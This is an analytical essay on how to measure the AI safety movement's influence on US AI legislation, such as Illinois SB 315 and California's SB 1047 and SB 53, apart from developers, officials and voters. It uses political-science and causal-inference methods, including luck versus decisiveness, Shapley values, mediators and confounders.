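# Separating the influence of the AI safety movement from that of allied companies, security officials and public opinion

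## The actors, the measures they share and what influence means

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of non-profit groups, funders, researchers and campaigners who press governments for rules against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon. Since 2025 American states have begun to pass laws of the kind the movement asks for. These laws are a poor measure of the movement's power because other people wanted them too, and some of those people are far richer and better connected than any advocacy group.

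In May 2026 the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5, and the House 110 to 0, for Senate Bill 315. It requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and hire outside auditors to check that they follow the plan. Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, backed the audits, as CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the law will bind, supported the bill throughout. In Massachusetts, 75% of voters supported a similar state bill in a poll that Anthropic paid for, according to the local broadcaster GBH (2026).

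Several actors can claim some credit for the passage of SB 315. Secure AI testified, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI has a claim too, because according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), lawmakers were trying to create a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Any legislator can also say that voters want this kind of law anyway. The amendments don't show whose influence mattered most either, because CBS News lists Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency together as the parties whose concerns they addressed.

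### Who wants what

Groups like Secure AI want binding rules that require the companies building the most capable AI systems to write safety plans, undergo audits and report incidents, and some in the movement want much more. But it is not always clear who belongs to the movement. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that during a 2026 congressional primary in Manhattan, the biggest backers of a political fund supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety. They could be counted as part of the movement or of the industry, and that choice determines which one is credited with their influence.

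Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, disagree about regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic calls for stricter rules and supports state laws, while OpenAI wants only federal regulation. OpenAI still testified for the Illinois bill, arguing that matching state laws could add up to a national standard. Three months later, the two companies disagreed over a tougher proposal in Massachusetts (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). An ally, meaning any actor that backs the same measure as the movement for whatever reason, can therefore oppose the movement on the next bill.

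National security officials work in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the offices that license exports. Their main interest in AI is the contest with China, particularly who gets the best chips. They don't form a single bloc either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Of those, 150,000 were for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

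The public is wary of AI and wants government to act, but it is less clear how much people care. Most voters in the November 2026 midterms thought AI does more harm than good, according to the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI was the deciding issue for 1% of voters.

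Technology trade groups and the White House have opposed state bills. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress fought SB 315 because they thought it too early to require audits when nobody had yet certified any auditors or agreed on safety standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026). Many in the industry would rather have one national rulebook than fifty state ones. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a safety bill by a fellow Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

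A person could fairly describe OpenAI as an ally of the movement in Illinois and its co-founder Greg Brockman as an opponent in Manhattan. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on elections) whose network ran ads against Bores, while Anthropic gave $20 million to the rival network that supported him. Both companies stress that the funds are independent of them.

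### The measures in dispute

Six measures come up repeatedly in arguments about the movement's influence:

- SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.
- SB 53, a lighter California law on transparency, which Newsom signed in September 2025.
- The RAISE Act, a New York law of December 2025 that makes large developers disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.
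- SB 315, the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which made Illinois the first state to require annual outside audits, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).
- Chip export controls, the federal limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China.
- Federal preemption, a national rule that would override state AI laws, and whose ten-year version the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

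### What counts as influence

Political scientists who study lobbying have argued for decades about what influence means, but they have a workable definition. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) takes it from Jack Nagel, who in 1975 defined influence as a causal relation between an actor's preferences and an outcome. An actor's influence is therefore the difference between the actual outcome and the one that would have occurred without that actor. Because the definition refers to preferences rather than effort, a group can have influence without doing anything, if legislators act on what they expect it to want.

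The clarity of the comparison depends partly on how precisely the outcome is defined. "SB 315 passed", "SB 315 passed with annual audits" and "SB 315's main duties start in 2028 instead of 2027" are three different outcomes. Secure AI might have made no difference to whether the bill passed but a large difference to what the audits must cover.

An estimate of influence also depends on which actor is removed from the comparison. If Secure AI had not testified, another non-profit might have done so with the same result. Without the whole movement, however, the bill might never have existed, because Illinois legislators modelled it on California and New York laws that the movement may have shaped. In such cases, Dür warns, a researcher who sees a proposal pass with hardly any lobbying may conclude that interest groups were ineffective, when in fact they had shaped the text before anyone introduced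 it.

People regularly mistake four other things for influence.

Activity is what a group does, including its letters, testimony and spending. By June 2026 the two AI super PAC networks had spent more than $37 million on congressional races, yet the industry's side gained little from its spending in November, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Groups also lobby for reasons other than changing policy, such as keeping their members happy.

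Access is the chance to make a case to decision-makers. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, complain that many of their colleagues studied access because influence was so hard to measure. The trade group TechNet had access in Illinois. Its representative told a committee in May that the audits would force private firms to make highly subjective judgements, but legislators kept the audits.

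Reputation is how influential other people believe a group to be. They may be right, but one famous win can keep a group's reputation high for years.

Success, which political scientists also call preference attainment, means getting the outcome one wanted, whoever caused it. By this definition, Secure AI and OpenAI both succeeded with SB 315 in Illinois, as did every voter who favours audits, including those who have never heard of the bill. Some successes are what the political theorist Brian Barry called luck, meaning that the actor would have got what it wanted without trying.

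### Three ways to measure it

Dür sorts the existing research into three methods.

In process tracing, a researcher uses documents, press reports and interviews to reconstruct the steps from a group's effort to the decision. Maria Green Cowles did this for the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of business leaders. She argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty behind Europe's single market. Her evidence was the group's access to political leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its campaign.

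Researchers assess attributed influence by surveying the groups themselves, their rivals or expert observers about how much influence the groups have. Surveys are inexpensive and can in principle cover every route to influence, including hidden ones, but they measure perceptions. In European trade policy, for example, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has all the influence.

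With preference attainment, the researcher compares the outcome with what each group wanted. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, who studied how four national governments settled their positions on European legislation, turned this into a subtraction:

score = |group's ideal − government's first position| − |group's ideal − government's final position|

A positive score means the government moved towards the group. The method doesn't require observing lobbying, so it can pick up influence that happened in private.

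Dür judges that process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. A process tracer needs evidence for every link in the causal chain, and some of those links are conversations that nobody wrote down. The Utah bill, for example, died in the state Senate after the White House sent its letter. To credit the letter, a strict process tracer would want to know which senators read it and whether any of them had meant to vote for the bill. If nobody will say, she may conclude that the letter had no effect, when she has only failed to find evidence of one.

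Preference attainment errs in the other direction, by overstating influence. If a legislature starts with no audit requirement and ends with an annual one, everybody who wanted annual audits gets the same high score, including those who did nothing. Dür notes an exception where a group helped elect legislators who already agreed with it. Those legislators' positions won't change, so the method will miss the group's influence.

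He recommends combining methods, in the hope that their opposite errors offset each other. That seems right, but the errors may not be the same size. At best, the two methods give a low estimate and a high one, with the truth somewhere between. For a law with as many backers as SB 315, the gap between those estimates could be very wide.

### Confounders and mediators

Much of the difficulty comes down to two kinds of third party, which look alike and call for opposite treatment.

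A confounder causes both the apparent cause and the apparent effect. Rain, for example, brings out umbrellas and slows traffic, so traffic is slower on days when many people carry umbrellas, even though the umbrellas don't slow it. In AI policy, an alarming new model could be a confounder. The House sponsor of SB 315 alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release to the public, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). If news of Mythos both energised campaigners and frightened legislators, then campaigning and legislation would have risen together even if the campaigners had persuaded no one.

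A mediator is a step that influence passes through. A dentist tells a father that his daughter should brush for longer, the father nags her, and she does. The dentist affected her brushing through the father's nagging. Similarly, if the movement persuaded a developer to support audits and the developer then persuaded the legislature, the developer's support is part of the movement's influence.

To measure the movement's total influence, a researcher has to hold confounders constant but not mediators. Failing to hold a confounder constant can credit the movement with policy changes it didn't cause, while holding a mediator constant hides the influence the movement had through it. The same actor can be both. Dür points out that public opinion can affect policy by itself and so make a group that happens to agree with it look more influential than it is. But groups also campaign to change public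 opinion, and to the extent that they succeed, it becomes one of the channels through which they influence policy.

### Why it matters who caused what

A foundation that pays for advocacy wants to know whether SB 315 would have passed on the developers' support alone. If so, the money could have done more elsewhere, perhaps on a bill the developers opposed.

Critics who say the movement has captured AI policy need the same information, because they are alleging influence, and a list of laws the movement liked shows only success. Their charge reflects a serious democratic worry. Dür and De Bièvre observe that if some groups constantly win, interest group politics may undermine the legitimacy of elected government. That worry is much weaker if the group keeps winning because most voters agree with it.

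A legislator drafting a stricter law than SB 315, one that OpenAI and Anthropic would both oppose, has to guess whether the advocates could win enough votes without the companies' support. The easy passage of SB 315, which both companies supported, is poor evidence that the advocates could.

The AI safety movement has to decide whether to spend its next dollar on lobbying legislators, persuading developers or campaigning among voters, and it can't choose well without knowing which of these worked before. Its own account of its influence is also unreliable. Dür notes that associations have a reason to exaggerate their influence, so that members feel the work is worthwhile, and a reason to play it down, because a group that looks powerful prompts others to organise against it.

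## Why shared preferences hide influence

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require AI safety audits. The AI safety movement, two frontier developers and most voters want it to pass. The bill has a 60% chance of passing if the movement does nothing and a 70% chance if it campaigns. These numbers are made up, because nobody knows the real ones for any actual bill.

The 60%, the bill's chance if the movement doesn't try, is the movement's luck in Brian Barry's sense. His term for the ten points that trying adds is decisiveness, as Lukes and Haglund explain in *Power and Luck* (2005). An actor's overall chance of success is the sum of the two:

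success = luck + decisiveness

0.70 = 0.60 + 0.10

If the movement campaigned for a hundred bills like this one, about seventy would pass, and about sixty of those would have passed without the campaign. Assuming the campaign never causes a bill to fail, it would be responsible for only about ten of the seventy laws. Nobody could tell which ten, because they would have the same sponsors and supporters as the other sixty.

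The same movement, with the same staff and budget, could face very different odds depending on where the developers stand:

| Developers' position | Luck | Success | Decisiveness | Share of passed bills that needed the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Divided | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Oppose | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 83% |

The movement is just as decisive when the developers support the bill as when they oppose it, but winning despite their opposition is much better evidence that the campaign mattered.

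Luck also limits decisiveness. If a bill already has a 95% chance of passing, no campaign can add more than five points. A movement with rich and well-placed allies will therefore have made little difference to many of the bills it won, even if it could have beaten those allies had they opposed it. For this reason, Barry measured an actor's power by how much opposition it can overcome, not by its decisiveness on a single bill. In Lukes and Haglund's example, Mexico's interests tend to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, which makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

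### Systematic luck

In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, the political scientist Keith Dowding argues that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky because of how society works. He calls this systematic luck. British farmers after the Second World War made up about 2% of voters and didn't live in particularly marginal seats, yet Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation, Dowding told Zan Boag of *New Philosopher* magazine, was that farming was strategically important, so the government wanted what the farmers wanted.

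The AI safety movement might be in the farmers' position. Suppose security officials want to keep advanced chips out of China for military reasons, and would impose export controls whatever campaigners thought. A campaigner who wants the same controls, because she worries about what anybody might build with the chips, would then get her policy without having influenced the decision. If this happened on enough issues, the movement would gain many wins and a reputation for power without having changed much. According to Dowding, a challenge to the group's interests shows whether it was powerful or only lucky, because only a powerful group can respond.

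Lukes and Haglund think this use of "luck" is a mistake. They argue that the word normally means chance or fate, and neither explains why the same people keep winning. Dowding's main example is capitalists, who seldom need to lobby against socialism because no government that wants re-election will try it. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians even if they don't intend to, because their investments affect the economy and the economy affects elections. Capitalists' power also differs between Scandinavia and other places, which suggests that political choices produced it. Lukes and Haglund say that calling the result luck treats inequality as if it were not a political matter.

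A second part of their objection, that people's preferences can be the product of power, matters more for AI policy. They cite John Gaventa's study of mine-owners and miners in the Appalachians, where the miners moved over time from open conflict to acquiescence. A researcher who arrived at the end would have found little disagreement and might have concluded that the owners were lucky that the miners agreed with them.

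Barry took a similar view of capitalists, even though Dowding had built on Barry's concept of luck. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003), Barry argued that people can deny that capitalists collectively have power over governments only by arbitrarily limiting the meaning of "power". He saw no plausible way to grant that voters have power over politicians while denying that capitalists do.

In the interview with Boag, Dowding replies to Lukes that luck was never supposed to mean pure chance. He agrees that privilege reproduces itself, but he thinks it matters whether people act to preserve their advantages or the advantages persist without anyone trying, because changing the situation would require a different intervention in each case.

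Much of this dispute goes away if the researcher says when the counterfactual starts. In the audit example, the bill had a 60% chance if the movement did nothing during that legislative session. Suppose the movement had spent the previous ten years convincing future executives and officials that AI was dangerous, and that without this work the bill would have had a 20% chance. Then 40 of the 60 percentage points that count as luck this session come from the movement's earlier work. Barry's sum still holds, but "luck" covers both allies who would have agreed anyway and allies whom the movement won over years ago. Lukes and Haglund are right that a snapshot can't separate the two. A researcher would still need evidence that the movement did win its allies over.

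*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) gives a test for telling power from mere benefit. A neighbour who happens to splash water on your parched garden has benefited you, but you had power over the splashing only if it would have stopped had you wanted it to. Suppose the movement decided audits were useless and asked for licences instead. If developers and officials kept backing audits, and the legislature kept passing audit requirements, the movement had been benefiting from those requirements without having power over them.

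Even if the law changed along with the movement's preferences, that would not establish influence. Abizadeh describes a small business owner who can't leave his town but enjoys low taxes because hundreds of similar owners could leave. When owners like him come to want better schools and higher taxes, the government provides those instead. Abizadeh calls this a form of power but accepts that the immobile owner's preferences cause nothing. Influence in Nagel's sense has to be causal, so the owner has none. The movement could be in the same position if it and the developers changed their minds together after reading the same research.

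### Three backers where two would do

Suppose a bill will pass if at least two of three backers support it: the movement, a large developer and a group of security officials. All three support it, so its passage is overdetermined. The bill would still have passed if any one of them had withheld support, so each backer's decisiveness is zero, even though the bill would have failed if any two had done so.

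Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, discuss the same structure in a committee of three that votes 3–0. They think it would be a mistake to conclude that no voter helped cause the result. They also consider the reply that only the group as a whole caused it, but find it implausible that a group could cause something to which none of its members contributed. Abizadeh gives another example, in which three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim in the trunk, a task that requires the strength of any two of them. Each could truthfully tell a court that the victim would have died without his help, but it would be strange to acquit all three.

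Abizadeh explains this with a test from legal theory. An action counts as a cause if it was part of a set of actual events that together were enough to produce the outcome, and would not have been enough without it. The movement and the developer together were enough to pass the bill, and would not have been without the movement, so the movement was a cause. The test must also exclude actions that come too late. An assassin who shoots a man at 3 a.m. did not cause his death if somebody else killed him at 2:30. Likewise, a developer that endorses a bill after every legislator has settled on a vote did not help cause its passage, even if it is listed as a supporter.

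People who want to divide the credit for a joint achievement often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To calculate it, we suppose that the backers join the campaign one at a time in a random order, and give all the credit to whoever turns a losing campaign into a winning one. Here that is always the second backer to join. Each backer comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

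The general formula for backer *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of backers, the sum runs over every set S of backers that leaves out *i*, and v is 1 if a set is enough to pass the bill and 0 if it isn't. For the movement, only two sets contribute: the developer alone and the officials alone. Each has a weight of 1/6, and together they make 1/3.

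It is tempting to read this as "the movement was responsible for a third of the bill's chances". That would be wrong, since the bill's chances without the movement were exactly the same. Someone can ask at least four sensible questions about the movement's role in this bill, and they have different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much would the chance of passage have fallen without the movement, given that the other two supported the bill? | 0 |
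| What is the movement's share if the backers split the credit by Shapley's rule? | 1/3 |
| If each of the others were as likely to oppose the bill as to support it, how often would the movement's choice settle the outcome? | 1/2 |
| If one of the three, picked at random, had dropped out, how often would the movement's support have been indispensable? | 2/3 |

The answer of one half comes from the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, a standard index of voting power. Two thirds comes from the method of Abizadeh and Vetta, who want to give partial credit to people who helped cause an outcome that didn't depend on them. A foundation deciding whether its grant changed anything should use zero. A journalist writing about who got the bill passed could reasonably mention all three backers, and if she had to divide the credit, a third each would be fair.

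The Shapley value also depends on counterfactuals that are hard to estimate, because a researcher has to know which combinations of backers would have been enough to pass the bill. Suppose the developer had a veto, so that the bill needed the developer plus either of the others. The developer's share then rises to two thirds, and the movement and the officials get a sixth each. The public record would show three endorsements and a signed law in both cases.

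### When an ally is the route

So far the allies have made up their own minds. Suppose instead that the movement's advocacy raises the chance that a developer endorses a bill from 0.3 to 0.6. The bill passes with probability 0.8 if the developer endorses it and 0.4 if not. Legislators pay no attention to the movement itself. The bill's chances are then

with advocacy: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

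without advocacy: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

so the total effect of the advocacy is 0.12.

A researcher who collected 200 such bills, half of them with advocacy, would expect to find this:

| | Developer endorsed | Developer did not endorse | All bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 48 of 60 passed (80%) | 16 of 40 passed (40%) | 64 of 100 passed |
| No advocacy | 24 of 30 passed (80%) | 28 of 70 passed (40%) | 52 of 100 passed |

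She knows that developers are powerful and worries that the movement is taking credit for their work. So she controls for endorsement, comparing endorsed bills only with other endorsed bills and unendorsed bills only with other unendorsed ones. The difference disappears, because endorsed bills pass 80% of the time and unendorsed bills 40%, whether or not anybody advocated for them. She has correctly found that the direct effect of advocacy, the part that doesn't run through the developer, is zero. But if she concludes that advocacy made no difference, she overlooks the twelve additional laws it produced through the developer.

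Her method would have been right if events had gone differently. Suppose the developer chooses first, for its own commercial reasons, and endorses 90 of the 200 bills. The advocates like to join campaigns that have corporate backing, so they campaign for 60 of those 90 bills and only 40 of the other 110. Legislators ignore the advocates, as before. This produces exactly the same table, but now the advocacy has no direct or indirect effect. The twelve-point gap is spurious, and controlling for endorsement correctly removes it.

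No statistical test on those 200 bills can distinguish the two histories. The researcher needs outside evidence about who acted first and why, including whether companies such as Anthropic would have endorsed the bills anyway.

Controlling for an ally's endorsement can even make helpful advocacy look harmful. Suppose a developer endorses a bill if the movement campaigns for it or if an AI incident frightens the developer's board. Incidents precede half of all bills, whether or not the movement campaigns. A bill with neither an endorsement nor an incident passes 40% of the time. An endorsement adds 20 points, and an incident adds another 20 because it frightens legislators too. Campaigning then raises a bill's average chance of passing from 60% to 70%. But among endorsed bills, those with a campaign pass 70% of the time and those without one pass 80% of the time, because the developer endorses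 a bill without a campaign only after an incident.

But a researcher who looks only at the endorsed bills, and has no record of the incidents, will conclude that campaigning lowers a bill's chances by ten points, when it actually raises them by ten. Endorsed bills without a campaign must have had an incident, since nothing else would have led the developer to endorse them, so they pass 80% of the time. Endorsed bills with a campaign had an incident only half the time, so they pass 70% of the time.

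### The diagram and its loops

Researchers often draw their assumptions as a causal diagram, in which each factor is a point and each arrow means that one factor affects another. A diagram for an AI safety bill would need at least these arrows:

- from the movement's campaign straight to the bill, for testimony and help with drafting;
- from the campaign to developers, security officials and public opinion, and from each of those to the bill;
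- from developers, officials and public opinion back to the campaign, because a company's staff may donate to it and a poll may tell campaigners which demands are popular;
- from common shocks, such as an alarming AI incident, to everybody at once.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than including it. A researcher who draws no arrow between the movement and the developers assumes that the movement had no influence through them.

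When the movement and its allies influence each other, it is difficult to control for confounders without also blocking mediators, because the same ally can be both. Standard causal diagrams don't allow loops, so an analyst has to represent each actor separately at each date. Suppose the movement campaigns for a bill in January, a developer endorses it in March, the movement campaigns again in May with the developer's encouragement, and the legislature votes in June. Controlling for the developer's March endorsement helps isolate the effect of the May campaign, but it also blocks any effect the January campaign had through the developer.

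The developer's support in March is now a mediator for the January campaign and a confounder for the May campaign, so the researcher can't estimate both campaigns' effects correctly with a single comparison. If she controls for that support, she leaves out the part of the January campaign's effect that came through it. If she doesn't, she may credit the May campaign with votes that the developer won.

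Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they study drugs whose doses doctors adjust as the patient responds. They can analyze the sequence step by step, but only with a record of everything important at each step. A hospital may have such records, but nobody has them for the private conversations between campaigners, company staff and legislators.

### Why regression can't split the credit

A researcher could record whether the movement and the developer backed each bill in a large set, then run a regression, which estimates the effect of each actor's support while holding the other's fixed. But if the two nearly always agree, she will have trouble separating their effects, even if we generously assume that neither influences the other and that there are no common shocks.

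Say there are 100 bills. The movement and the developer both back 48 of them, and 36 of those pass. Neither backs 48 others, and 12 of those pass. They disagree on only four bills. The movement alone backs two of these and the developer alone backs the other two, and one bill from each pair passes. An ordinary linear regression estimates that each actor's support adds 25 percentage points to a bill's chances.

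If the movement's second solo bill had also passed, the regression would estimate that the movement's support adds 50 points and the developer's adds nothing. If the developer's second solo bill had passed instead, the estimates would be reversed. The two estimates add up to 50 points in every case, so the data are quite informative about the actors' combined effect. But the split depends entirely on the four bills that only one actor supported, and another thousand bills on which the two agree would not change it.

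Statisticians measure this with the variance inflation factor. With two actors it is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between their positions. In the example r is 0.92, so the factor is about 6.5. This makes the margin of error on each estimate about two and a half times as wide as if the positions were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 it would be about seven times as wide. If the two actors never disagreed, the regression could not separate their influence, because any split of the 50 points between them would fit equally well.

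Dropping the developer from the regression removes the instability, but only by attributing the developer's influence to the movement. In the original version of the example, the movement's estimated effect would rise from 25 points to 48. The new estimate would also have a much narrower margin of error, so a careless reader might prefer it.

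## Frontier developers as allies

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency bill for the most powerful AI models, on September 8, 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it three weeks later. How much credit the AI safety movement deserves for Anthropic's support depends on why the company backed the bill, and there are at least four plausible reasons.

| Why a company backs a safety law | What a researcher should expect to find | What it means for the movement's influence |
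|---|---|---|
| The movement persuaded it | Its position shifts after contact with campaigners, while the bill and the company's costs stay the same | The company is a mediator, so the movement shares in whatever the company achieves |
| Its founders already believed in such laws | Its position predates the campaign, and it backs some measures that cost it money | The movement was lucky in its ally, unless it shaped the founders' beliefs years earlier |
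| It gains commercially | Its support depends on its own costs compared with its rivals' | The company is a separate cause, unless it is escaping a stricter law that the movement made likely |
| It expects the law to pass anyway | It endorses late, and former opponents come round at about the same time | The endorsement adds little, and the credit goes to whoever made the law likely |

A company can gain commercially from supporting a bill in several ways. If the law would cost it little because it already complies, it will probably describe the bill as standard practice and lose interest when someone proposes stricter requirements. If it hopes to burden its rivals, it will probably lobby hardest over which companies the law covers. If it wants to prevent a stricter bill from passing, its enthusiasm will probably fade once that bill has failed.

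A company, or even a single executive, can have several of these motives at once. Even if the movement did persuade a company, that company might have made the same endorsement anyway, out of sincere belief or for commercial reasons.

Anthropic's statements fit more than one row of the table. In July 2024 it told a California Assembly committee that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic 2024). It cited its chief executive's 2023 Senate testimony and its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for testing models and tightening security as the models become more capable. Both were older than the bill it was writing about, so the campaign for that bill didn't give Anthropic the idea, though an earlier conversation with campaigners might have.

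Some evidence also supports the commercial motive. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without it, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Both a company that sincerely wanted to keep disclosing and one that wanted its competitors to bear the same costs would say this.

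The claim that the movement persuaded developers has the least direct evidence. In its letters, Anthropic attributes its changes of position to changes in the text of the bills and doesn't credit any campaigner's argument. But a company writing to a governor has little reason to mention who persuaded it, so the omission is weak evidence against persuasion.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Researchers could compare the two California bills, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both and only one became law.

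| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors (groups that promote the bill) | Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action | Secure AI Project, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
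| Safety duties | Write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and don't release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| New regulator | Yes, a Board of Frontier Models | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
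| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's final position | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024. In its letter, it objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company over a poor safety plan before any harm had occurred. It wanted companies to write and publish their own plans, and to share liability if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes, and said it might do so if they made only some.

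Wiener said that the August amendments to the bill took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was "not certain of this". People who cite this letter as an endorsement overstate Anthropic's support. Google and Meta had also raised concerns, and OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government, as ThePrint reported.

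Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act. But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and so might give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its final report on June 17, 2025. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the report didn't endorse a particular bill but recommended an approach of "trust, but verify".

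SB 53 began that January as a much smaller bill. Its title mentioned only whistleblowers, foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers (FastDemocracy, 2025). Wiener added the transparency duties in July, after the working group had reported. He then narrowed the bill with amendments that took effect on September 5. They dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8.

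### How far SB 53 had got without Anthropic

Before the endorsement, SB 53 had passed five votes unopposed. It passed two Senate committees 13–0 and 6–0 and the Senate floor 37–0, then two Assembly committees 12–0 and 10–0 (California Legislature, 2025). These votes might suggest that the bill would have passed without the endorsement.

But most of those votes came before Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53. The Senate passed the bill "under its previous language", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, so its 37–0 vote is weak evidence of support for those duties. Only the 10–0 committee vote came after the change.

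On September 12, four days after Anthropic endorsed the bill, the Assembly passed the final text by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Eight more senators voted against the bill than in the Senate's first floor vote, most likely because it had gained duties that some of them disliked. Comparing the two Senate votes therefore doesn't show how the endorsement affected support.

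The endorsement might have mattered more to the governor, who had vetoed the previous bill. KQED reported then that it "may help convince Newsom". However, his staff had apparently already been involved. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), Wiener thanks the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". The endorsement could have helped persuade Newsom if he was still undecided, but it came too late if he had already privately accepted the September 5 text. The announcement credits the working group and doesn't mention Anthropic, but a governor has good reason not to say that an AI company persuaded him to sign a safety law.

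The movement may also have had some influence through SB 1047, even though the bill failed. Newsom convened the working group in response to the bill, and SB 53 drew on the group's report. Without SB 1047, Wiener might have had no report to build on, and Newsom might not have publicly committed to finding a better approach.

### Too many changes at once

Anthropic gave lukewarm approval to the bill that failed and endorsed the one that became law, but its support wasn't the only thing that changed. The first bill included audits, a regulator and large penalties, while the second mostly requires disclosure. By the time of the second bill, the governor also had a report from his own experts that recommended something similar. Any one of these changes could explain the different result.

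To isolate the effect of Anthropic's endorsement, a researcher would need to know what Newsom would have done with SB 1047 if Anthropic had fully endorsed it, or with SB 53 if Anthropic had stayed silent. His decisions on the two bills are hard to compare because other things changed between September 2024 and September 2025, including the AI models and the prospects for a federal law.

Newsom's stated reasons don't resolve this either. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that the governor's working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. If Newsom's published objection had been his only reason for vetoing SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.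 Perhaps he cared more about the burden on companies than his veto message suggested, or perhaps the working group's report and Anthropic's support made a similar bill safer to sign.

The changes were also not independent. Anthropic said it preferred SB 53 because of its text, and a lighter text presumably made Newsom more willing to sign, so the text is a confounder for the effect of the endorsement. But Anthropic had also spent the previous year asking for a lighter text, and if those requests shaped the bill, the text is a mediator of Anthropic's influence. The company could have greatly influenced SB 53 through the drafting even if its endorsement had no effect.

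Its requests of July 2024 do look a lot like SB 53. It had asked for a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents instead of 72 hours, for whistleblower rules that excluded contractors, and for companies to publish redacted safety plans and keep the full copies for five years. It had also asked legislators to drop a requirement that cloud providers vet customers who buy large amounts of computing power. SB 53 met all of these requests.

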